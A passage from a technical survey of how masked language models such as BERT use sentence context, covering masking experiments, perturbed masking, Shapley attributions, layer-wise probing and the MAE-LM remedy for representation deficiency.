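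On average, BERT used about 75% of the context words and the BiLSTM about 30%. BERT's share did not change with sentence length, while the BiLSTM's fell from 35% in sentences of fewer than 25 words to 10% in those of more than 50. BERT used the words directly beside the target about 90% of the time and words more than 20 places away about 65% of the time. The BiLSTM used words at that distance 10% of the time or less. Both models used more context to predict nouns, verbs and adjectives than to predict articles and prepositions.

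Kim and colleagues found that a word's influence falls with distance. This is compatible with BERT's frequent use of distant words, because a word counts as used if it helps keep the loss within 0.2 of its starting value, and many words with weak influence can do that together.

The masks themselves may also explain part of the 75%. Once a quarter of the context is hidden, the sentence contains about twice as many masks as BERT's typical training input. If extra masks make predictions worse regardless of which words they replace, the loss will rise even when the hidden words are unimportant. A share that stays constant across sentence lengths would fit this explanation. The BiLSTM had the same training and tolerated far more masks, but it relies mostly on nearby words, so distant masks may affect its predictions less.

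In another test, Lai and colleagues began with all the context masked and revealed it outwards from the target. BERT's loss came within 0.2 of its full-sentence value when the visible window covered about 78% of the context, compared with about 50% for the BiLSTM.

They also widened the window on one side at a time, keeping the other side visible. In sentences of up to 25 words, BERT used up to 16 words on each side of a noun. For articles and other determiners, it used up to 14 words on the left and 18 on the right, where the determiner's noun normally appears in English. The BiLSTM used only one word on the left of a determiner and three on the right.

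The researchers then tested whether BERT needs the distant words for a practical task. They trained it further to recognise names while preventing each token from attending to the farthest 22% of the sentence. It scored 90.6, compared with 90.8 with full attention and 90.3 with attention limited to five tokens on each side. A word can thus affect the probability of a masked word without helping much with another task, although the further training also gave the model a chance to adapt.

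### Which words are essential

In their last procedure, Lai and colleagues reversed the order and hid the most helpful word first. They continued until the prediction was as poor as with the whole sentence masked, and called the hidden words essential. BERT reached this point after about 35% of its context was hidden, and the BiLSTM after about 20%.

In the invented example, "hairy" has a probability of 0.004 when every word is masked. The procedure first hides "dog", which leaves a probability of 0.05, and then "is", which lowers it to 0.003. It stops there, with "my" still visible and the probability slightly lower than when every word is masked.

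Something similar must happen in BERT, since it predicts the target no better from the remaining 65% of words than from a row of masks. Kim and colleagues found that revealing a single word generally helps, but they averaged over every word in the sentence. Here the most helpful words are already hidden, and some of the rest may make a different word more likely. The 65% also depends on BERT's prediction for a fully masked sentence. If that prediction is unusually poor, as it seems to be for BERT without positions based on the earlier estimates, the procedure has to hide more words to match it.

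The essential words were closer to the target than context words in general. In BERT, they were on average 6.25 places away, against 9.37 for all context words, and 2.91 steps away along the links of the grammatical tree, against 3.63. For nouns, the most frequent essential words were the noun's article, preposition and adjective. For verbs, they included the subject, the object and punctuation. These lists partly reflect how common such relations are, because most verbs have a subject whether or not the prediction depends on it. The distances are better evidence because Lai and colleagues compare them with the distances for all context words.

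Overlap between words lowers the first procedure's count and raises the last one's. With "barked" and "leash", the first procedure can hide one clue without losing the target but then has to keep the other, so it counts one word as used. The last procedure has to hide both before the target is lost, so it counts two as essential. With "two" and "three", both words are used, but hiding one is enough to lose the target. Neither 75% nor 35% is therefore a direct count of the words that influence a prediction.

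### Perturbed masking

Hiding words cumulatively doesn't give a separate score for each pair of words. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, obtain one by hiding just two words of the sentence. They first mask the target *i* and store its final hidden state. They then also mask a context word *j* and store the target's new hidden state. The influence of *j* on *i* is

f(i, j) = d(h_i with only i masked, h_i with i and j masked),

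where d is a measure of difference. One version uses the Euclidean distance between the two hidden states, and the other uses the drop in the probability of the original word. A sentence of 20 tokens has 380 ordered pairs but needs only 210 runs, because the run with "dog" and "hairy" both masked serves for the influence of each on the other.

Like reconstruction probing, the method has the advantage of needing no trained classifier. Wu and colleagues applied it to BERT-base and used the scores to build a grammatical tree for each sentence, with an algorithm that picked the tree whose links had the highest total influence. They measured how often the trees linked a word to its correct head. The simplest baseline always used the next word as the head.

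| Method | Short newspaper sentences | 1,000 mixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| Drop in probability | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Always the next word | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| BERT with random weights, hidden-state method | 16.9% | 10.2% |

All the methods received the correct root of the tree, which slightly raises the scores. Wu and colleagues' method has a small lead over the next-word rule, and they conclude that the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local. The lead on the mixed sentences grows if the direction of the links is ignored, with scores of 52.1% against 39.9%. Some of the errors come from different conventions. In "on Sunday", their method made "on" the head, while the reference trees use "Sunday".

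The distance version gave better trees, but it measures the prediction less directly, since a hidden state can move a long way without changing which word scores highest. The drop in probability avoids this problem but makes changes in the probability of unlikely words look tiny. Log odds would be a natural third version, but Wu and colleagues don't report it.

Both versions also give low scores to context words that provide overlapping information. Hiding "barked" leaves "leash" visible, so the prediction for "dog" hardly changes. A weak link in the resulting tree can mean either that two words are unrelated or that a third word provides the same information as one of them.

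*Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking* (2024) describes a system that uses perturbed masking to improve a text by editing one token at a time. The system picks the token with the weakest influence on its neighbours, on the assumption that this token fits worst.

### Storage cost in sentence comprehension

Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, use the same comparison to study human reading. Storage cost is the burden that unfulfilled expectations about a sentence place on a reader's memory. In "the reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president", a reader who has reached "Mary" is still waiting for three verbs. Traditional measures use a grammar to count such missing elements. The new measure is based on how much each earlier word changes BERT's predictions for the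 rest of the sentence.

To compute the storage cost at word *k*, the researchers leave the earlier words visible and mask everything from *k* onwards. They then hide one earlier word, *i*, and compare BERT's predictions at every future position *m*:

P(i, k) ≈ Σ_m D_KL(q_m with word i ‖ q_m without word i)

Here q_m is BERT's probability distribution at position *m*, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits. The storage cost is the sum over all the earlier words:

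storage(k) = Σ_{i<k} P(i, k)

At the third word of "my dog is hairy", for example, the first input is "my dog [MASK] [MASK]". Comparing the model's predictions at the last two positions with its predictions there for "my [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]" gives the contribution of "dog". Divergence works better here than the log odds of a target word, because a reader doesn't yet know which words will follow.

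Adding the divergences assumes that the masked words are independent given the context. BERT predicts each masked word separately, so it provides no joint probabilities. Kajikawa and colleagues call the assumption strong and unrealistic for language.

Adding the divergences for each gap can give a total that is too high or too low. Suppose that the next two words must be "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and that an earlier word shows they are "San Francisco". The true divergence is 1 bit, because there was one choice between two cities, but the sum is 2 bits, one for each gap. Now suppose that without the earlier word the model also allows "San Angeles" and "Los Francisco", so that all four pairs are equally likely, and that the earlier word rules out these two extra pairs. The true divergence is again 1 bit, but the sum is zero because the probabilities in each gap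 stay at one half.

The measure nonetheless agrees with some well-known differences in sentence difficulty. Kajikawa and colleagues generated 30 pairs of sentences with the same words, one with nested clauses like the example about Mary and one with clauses that follow each other. The total storage cost averaged 303 bits for the nested sentences and 251 for the others. In another 30 pairs, sentences like "the actor who the doctor called praised the reporter" averaged 171 bits, while easier ones like "the actor who called the doctor praised the reporter" averaged 132.

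In a collection of 13,263 sentences, the measure of storage cost correlated moderately (0.34) with a grammar-based count. It also improved predictions of five reading-time measures from two large datasets, beyond what word length, position, frequency and GPT-2's probabilities explained. Higher storage cost was associated with longer times on four of the five measures. It was associated with shorter times on the fifth, which runs from a reader's first look at a word to the first move past it.

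Adding the grammar-based count to the new measure still improved three of the five predictions, so the two measures seem to capture partly different causes of difficulty. Results with BERT-large and RoBERTa were broadly similar, but the researchers didn't test newer encoders such as ModernBERT.

The reading-time results support the measure as a predictor of human behaviour, but they don't confirm that it divides information correctly among the words. If two earlier words each suffice to predict a later one, hiding either alone has no effect, so the sum omits the information they share. If they predict it only in combination, the sum counts their joint effect twice. Kajikawa and colleagues suggest comparing the upcoming words predicted from the whole context with those predicted from no context. This would avoid dividing the information, but it needs a reliable prediction made without context.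 The obvious way to get one from BERT would be to mask the whole sentence, which is the masked input least like its training data.

A next-word model could provide joint probabilities for the future words, but it has no simple way to leave out a word in the middle. It would have to insert every vocabulary word in the empty place and weight the results by their probabilities, at every step of the sentence. Kajikawa and colleagues consider this too much computation.

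### Static information in a left-to-right model

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) swap words instead of hiding them, so no place in the sentence is left empty. They measure a word's "static information", which is how strongly the word affects a model's answers before a sentence has added anything to its meaning. They mainly use Llama 3.2-1B, a next-word prediction model with about a billion parameters.

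They put each of 800 words into the same 150 questions, such as one about the gender of "Newton". Each question has a short list of possible answers. The static information of a word is the average, over the questions, of

JS(answers with this word ‖ average answers over all 800 words).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint. The order of the two distributions doesn't matter. If a word gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers and the average word gives 0.5 to each, the midpoint is (0.7, 0.3) and the divergence is about 0.10.

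The baseline is the average of the answers over all the words. Cho and colleagues note that an empty input would be simpler, but they prefer the average because it cancels general biases towards some answers. A word therefore scores zero if it produces the average answers, even if those differ from the answers to an empty input.

A left-to-right model doesn't fill a marked gap, so the method also needs a different way to score answers. The researchers append each possible answer to the question, compute the model's loss for the whole sequence, and apply the softmax to the negative losses. For example, losses of 3.2 for "male", 9.0 for "female" and 10.0 for "non-binary" give probabilities of about 0.996, 0.003 and 0.001. These probabilities cover only the listed answers, not the whole vocabulary as BERT's predictions do.

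Another difference is that attention is causal, so the hidden states of "Newton" in "The gender of Newton:" reflect only that word and the three before it. "Static" is a loose term here, as in reconstruction probing, because the word still passes through all the layers.

Words with specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, had more static information than general ones, and rare words tended to have more than common ones. Nine other models, including BERT-base, gave similar results. The ranking also held among two-token words, so it isn't just an effect of how many tokens a word has.

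Cho and colleagues argue that frequency alone would be a poor measure of information. By that measure, a token that never occurred in training would carry infinite information. But its embedding would still be random, so it would probably have little effect on the output. How often a word is the target is therefore a separate question from how much it affects predictions of other words.

They also placed each word in 128 sentence templates and compared its hidden states. The states of words with little static information generally varied more between sentences, which suggests that they contain more information from the context. This resembles Kim and colleagues' idea that function words can hold more information about their neighbours, but it doesn't show that the extra information would help a masked language model predict a masked word.

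### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley values that can divide a gain between identity and position also offer a compromise between revealing and hiding. They average a word's contribution over every order in which the words could become visible. For *n* words, the value of word *i* is

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|).

S runs over all sets of the other words, v(S) is the result when only the words in S are visible, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets with the same size as S. The formula averages the word's contributions within each size and then across sizes. The smallest set corresponds to revealing the word when all the others are hidden, and the largest to hiding it when all the others are visible.

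With two words, there are only those two cases, so "barked" gets (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and "two" gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3. In both examples the values add up to the total gain of 6, which they don't under either procedure alone. But as with identity and position, the averages don't show the interaction. They are the same for words that duplicate each other and words that help only together.

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) applied this method to masked language models, but not to predicting masked words. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa to identify grammatical features, such as the tense of "read" in a given sentence. The 247 tasks covered 42 languages. The result v(S) was the classifier's accuracy, rescaled so that a fully masked sentence scored 0 and an unmasked one scored 100.

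| Share of the result, in percent | Words before | The word itself | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 24.3 | 58.9 | 16.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 27.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 |

Both models relied more on the words before than on those after, although nothing in their design favours either side. Acs and colleagues attribute the difference to language, but caution that most of the languages they tested are Indo-European. Some tasks departed sharply from the average. When the classifier predicted the grammatical case of Hindi proper nouns, the next word received over 70% of the credit and the noun itself −12%, meaning that seeing the noun made the classifier less accurate on average.

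They also write that adding two words to a set improves the result by exactly the sum of their Shapley values. This is true of the complete set but not in general. For example, when "barked" is already visible, adding "leash" improves the result by 0, although its Shapley value is 3.

The main drawback is that the number of sets doubles with every word. Acs and colleagues kept the number manageable by grouping the input into nine units by position: the word itself, each of the three positions on either side, and one group for everything farther away in each direction. This requires 2⁹ = 512 experiments per task, or about 126,000 for all 247 tasks.

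For one target in a 20-word sentence, the 19 context words can be hidden or visible in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. A single run predicts all the masked words at once, so covering every target takes about a million runs, compared with 210 for perturbed masking. Averaging over a random sample of 100 orders of hiding the words would take only about 1,800 runs for one target, but it would introduce some sampling error.

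Most of these combinations also hide around half the sentence, far more than BERT's training did. Shapley values don't depend on a single order, but they bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A masked diffusion model would suit this calculation better because its training covers all masking rates.

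## How the prediction at a masked position develops through the layers

Hiding context words shows which ones a prediction depends on, but not in which layers the model uses them. Researchers can study this by reading the hidden state at the masked position after each layer. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) demonstrates this method with an interactive tool of the same name.

### One mask followed through BERT

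The exBERT paper masks "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". It also runs BERT-base on *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and gives every word in the book grammatical labels. For each layer, exBERT finds the 50 tokens in the book whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to the state at the mask. The labels of these tokens indicate what kind of word the state at the mask resembles.

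At layer 1 (exBERT counts from 0), the neighbours are mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and the masked position attends most strongly to itself. Some verbs appear at layer 5, and at layer 6 the neighbours clearly indicate a verb. Prepositions then appear alongside verbs for some layers. By the last layer the state resembles a verb again, and Hoover and colleagues list "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe" as likely words, but not "escape". BERT seems to determine the grammatical category several layers before the specific word.

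The tool can also search by the outputs of the attention heads. At layer 5, where the hidden state only partly resembled a verb, the head outputs already matched verbs. In 18 of the 50 matches, the heads attended most to the verb's direct object, which is the role of "din" in the example. Heads 6 and 9 together detect direct objects, which no single head in that layer does, but they also pick up determiners.

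These results all come from one sentence and one book. Punctuation and determiners are common in any English text, so a state without useful information would often match them by chance. The matches at early layers don't show that BERT would predict common words if it stopped there, though they look like a preference for such words.

### What each way of reading a layer can get wrong

A nearest-neighbour search always returns 50 tokens, even if none of them is close. They are most likely to be distant in the early layers, because [MASK] has its own static embedding, unlike that of any word. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, plotted the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" in a smaller masked model. In the first layer, the masked occurrences formed their own cluster, and they separated by word only in higher layers. The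 few dimensions with extreme values that Luo and colleagues found in BERT can also dominate the cosine similarity.

A trained classifier can detect information that has little effect on the cosine. However, it may detect information that the model never uses, or learn the task from the training examples while relying little on the hidden states. If a classifier fails, the information may still be present, since a more flexible classifier might detect it.

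The remaining method, called the logit lens, applies the prediction head to an intermediate hidden state, as if the model ended there. It needs no training and gives word probabilities, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it relies on the state already being in the format that the output layer takes as input. Intermediate states often aren't in that format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in the next-word models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. At a masked position, the equivalent error would be to predict [MASK]. The tuned lens reduces such errors by training a small correction for each layer, but both lenses are designed mainly for models that normalise the input to each sublayer, whereas BERT normalises after each sublayer.

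BERT's prediction head adds the same bias toward common words at every layer where researchers apply it. When it predicts common words from the lower layers, those predictions could therefore come from the head rather than from the hidden states.

Even a reliable reading wouldn't show what the later layers do with the information. *PatchLens* notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. To test whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes, as in a transplant.

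### Visible words take in most of their context early

The prediction at a masked position draws on the states of visible words, so its development depends partly on how quickly the layers add context to those states. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) measured this in BERT-base with words that belong to several semantic classes. "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". A static embedding is the same in both sentences, so a classifier can tell the two uses apart only by using context.

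They used Wikipedia text in which words are labeled with 34 such classes. For each class and each layer, they trained a small network to decide whether a word's hidden state belonged to the class. The test set had about 2.7 million occurrences, with at most 100 for each combination of a word and a class. A combination counted as correct if the network was right for at least half of its occurrences. The score is F1, which is lowered by both missed and wrongly assigned classes and is 1 if there are none.

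| Layer, counting from 1 | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.766 |
| 6 | 0.777 |
| 7 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.810 |
| 9 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.828 |
| 11 | 0.830 |
| 12 | 0.831 |

The largest single gain, 0.043, comes between the first and second layers. The total gain is 0.186, of which 65% comes by layer 5 and less than 2% in the top two layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strongest contextualisation happens in the lower layers and that the top two mainly predict masked words.

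The classifiers account for much of the starting score of 0.645. When the researchers gave every word a random vector and averaged the vectors in each sentence, the classifiers still reached 0.630, because they could learn which context words go with which class. Averaging BERT's static embeddings gave 0.670, which was higher than the score for BERT's first layer. From the third layer on, BERT scored higher than all the averages, and the later gains are better evidence of contextualisation than the scores themselves.

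Zhao and colleagues also limited how many words BERT received on each side of the labelled word. Two words on each side helped a lot, four helped further, and larger windows added little. In "The Azande speak Zande", the classifier recognised "Zande" as a language only when "speak" was visible. When BERT received the word alone, all layers did about equally badly, so the extra layers helped only when there was context. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that BERT uses about 75% of the context to predict a masked word. Both findings can be true, because identifying a broad class requires much less information than predicting an exact word.

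### Losing and recovering the word

The top layers of a masked model have to turn context into a specific word, even at visible positions. To examine how this affects the word's own identity, Voita and colleagues trained a masked model, a next-word model and a translation model on the same text, each with six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. They estimated the mutual information between each token's hidden state and the token itself, which is the number of bits the state provides about the token.

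To measure this, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens and sorted their hidden states into 10,000 clusters. Suppose that "is" and "was" are equally common. If every cluster contains only one of the two words, the cluster determines the word and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every cluster is three quarters one word and one quarter the other, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

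In the next-word model, information about the input token fell with each layer. In the masked model it fell at first, then rose in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding and the second token reconstruction. A nearest-neighbour test on 100 words, each mixed with other words that had similar static embeddings, gave the same pattern.

A plausible reason is that the masked model was trained with BERT's recipe. When the model has to predict the token at a position without a mask, the visible word is correct only half the time, so the model can't simply copy it and has to check it against the context. At positions with a random word, information about the visible word decreased through the layers while information about the correct word increased, as expected under this explanation.

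The word may not be entirely lost, because the clusters reflect only the main differences between hidden states and could miss a weak trace of the static embedding. The upper layers could amplify that trace as well as reconstruct the word from its neighbours. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that classifiers recognised a word's dictionary form less well at BERT-large's last layer than at the input, so any recovery there was incomplete.

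Information about a token's immediate neighbours was strongest at the second layer and then declined, so a contextualised word may be most informative about its neighbours well before the last layer. Reconstruction probing transplants the stored states from every layer, so the masked positions can use the early ones, but they also receive later states that may be more about the visible word itself.

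### Words read alone and in sentences

In *Where meaning lives* (January 2026), Tikhomirova and Wulff studied larger and newer models: five encoders (including BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large) and five next-word models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They tested how well the models' hidden states predict 58 properties of words, such as how common a word is, how concrete people consider it and how pleasant its associations are.

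They obtained a vector for each word in three ways: by giving the model the word alone, by putting it into the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its hidden states over 50 sentences from web text. For each layer, they fitted linear regressions to random subsets of 4,000 words and tested them on words left out of the fitting.

Their main measure subtracts the result for shuffled ratings from the result for real ones:

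selectivity = R² with real ratings − R² with shuffled ratings.

R² on new data can be negative, since a bad regression can do worse than always predicting the average. If a layer has an R² of 0.50 with real ratings and −0.10 with shuffled ones, its selectivity is 0.60.

Context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and every property improved. The average over 50 sentences worked best, but the question gave much of the same benefit. The question is the same for every word and contains no clue to the word's meaning, so its advantage over the word alone must come from how the model processes the word, perhaps because a complete sentence is closer to the model's training text. This may also partly explain the poor results for isolated words in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

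The layers where the information seemed to be also depended on the method. Selectivity had sharper peaks in later layers for words read alone, but stayed at 80–90% of its peak through large parts of the network for words read in context. Word frequency was generally easiest to recover in early layers, and properties such as concreteness and pleasantness in later ones. The early peak for frequency fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's static embeddings encode it.

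No final layer had the highest selectivity for any property. This agrees with the idea that the last layers specialise in prediction, but the evidence for encoders depends on the measure. If the best layers were spread evenly, 20% would lie in the last fifth of the network. In encoders, the share is 7.4% by selectivity, which subtracts the shuffled result, and 29.7% by R² with real ratings alone. In the next-word models, it is below 1% by both measures.

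Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that a lower score means a linear regression can't easily recover the information, which may still be present. They studied only visible words, so their results don't show whether the prediction at a masked position develops in newer encoders as it does in the exBERT example.

### Dimensions that only [MASK] uses

A masked position starts with almost no information about the sentence and ends with a detailed prediction. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, argue that developing this prediction takes up part of the hidden state that visible words then can't use. For example, if the hidden states of masks varied in three dimensions but those of visible words varied only in the first two, the third dimension would carry no information in text without masks.

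Their argument concerns rank, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors occupies. At the input, masks differ only in their position embeddings, which occupy few directions, about a dozen by Song and Zhong's estimate for BERT's position vectors. At the output, the states have to produce different word probabilities for countless contexts. If H contains the final masked states and E the static embeddings, training pushes the product of the two towards the true log probabilities T:

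H Eᵀ ≈ T + a constant for each position.

The product can't have a higher rank than H. Language is varied enough that T has a very high rank, so H must too. The rank of the masked states therefore has to grow through the layers.

The next step is a proof by contradiction. Meng and colleagues assume that the masked states use only directions that visible words also use. Each attention sublayer averages vectors and so makes them more alike. If r is the distance of the visible words' states from a set in which all states are identical, they derive a limit of the form

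new r ≤ 4ε r³,

where ε depends on the model's weights and on how the masked states combine the visible ones. With 4ε = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. The visible states would soon become practically identical, and the masked states with them. This contradicts the growth in rank, so the masks must use some directions of their own.

The proof has serious gaps. With a starting distance of 2, the same formula gives limits of 8 and then 512, which rule nothing out. The proof also leaves out the feed-forward sublayers and the addition of each sublayer's input to its output, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Their method comes from a 2021 paper by Dong and colleagues, who showed that the output of attention alone loses rank with depth. The contradiction could therefore result from the missing parts of the model, whether or not masks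 and visible words share directions.

The measurements are better evidence. Meng and colleagues ran RoBERTa-base on about 5 million tokens, once with 15% masked and once with none. For each layer, they calculated the effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance. For example, if four directions accounted for 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, the effective rank would be 2. RoBERTa's effective rank was roughly between 400 and 500 out of 768 dimensions, judging by the axis of their chart. It was lower without masks in almost all layers, and the gap was larger in the deeper ones. The effective rank of the masked states alone grew with depth. The gap was similar when they used BERT's original mix of masked, unchanged and random targets.

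The proposed remedy, MAE-LM, keeps [MASK] out of the main network, an encoder that processes only the visible words, with their original positions. A smaller four-layer network then receives the encoder's output together with [MASK] vectors for the gaps, and predicts the missing words. After training, developers keep only the encoder. Training takes about as long as for RoBERTa because the encoder's inputs are shorter.

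MAE-LM closed the gap in effective rank. It averaged 86.1 on GLUE, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same 16 gigabytes of text. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in a passage, its F1 score was 84.1, against 81.5 for the RoBERTa model.

| Treatment of the masked positions | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| [MASK] in the encoder, as usual | 85.2 |
| The same, with the extra network added | 85.1 |
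| [MASK] in the encoder, but reset before the extra network | 85.9 |
| Random words instead of [MASK] in the encoder | 85.1 |
| No [MASK] in the encoder (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

Adding the extra network alone did not help. Resetting the masked states between the two networks produced most of the benefit, even though the encoder still processed [MASK]. With the reset, the encoder no longer had to build its predictions at the masked positions, so the harm to visible words seems to come mainly from that task and much less from the presence of an artificial token. The random words avoided reserved dimensions but also corrupted the encoder's context, which may have cancelled the benefit.

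### A possible reason why transplanted words are poor clues

Reserved dimensions might explain why, in reconstruction probing, contextualising the source token added almost nothing in BERT and lowered the average score in RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In the input with an uncontextualised source (SP), "dog" passes through the layers surrounded by masks and can pick up components in the directions that masks use. The transplanted states lack these components because they come from a complete sentence. If masked positions respond more readily to a word that has these components, the transplant would make the source token a weaker clue, even when its stored states contain useful context.

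None of these studies tested this hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Attention multiplies every state by learned matrices before passing it on, so information can move from the directions of visible words to those of masks, as it does whenever a masked model fills a gap in an ordinary sentence. Meng and colleagues compared whole sets of states with and without masks, but they didn't report whether a given visible word's state changes when the masks around it are removed. They also found a similar gap with BERT's masking recipe, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why the transplant did more harm in RoBERTa than in BERT.

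A modified transplant could test whether missing mask components cause the loss in RoBERTa. Researchers could store the states of "dog" from a sentence in which "dog" is visible but about 15% of the other words are masked. If the loss shrank even though these states contained somewhat less context, the missing mask components would be a likely cause. MAE-LM would allow another version of the test, because its encoder never processes masks. Researchers could encode "dog" once alone and once in its full sentence, then pass each result to the smaller network with every other position masked. Both encodings would be computed without masks, though the isolated word would still be an unfamiliar input.
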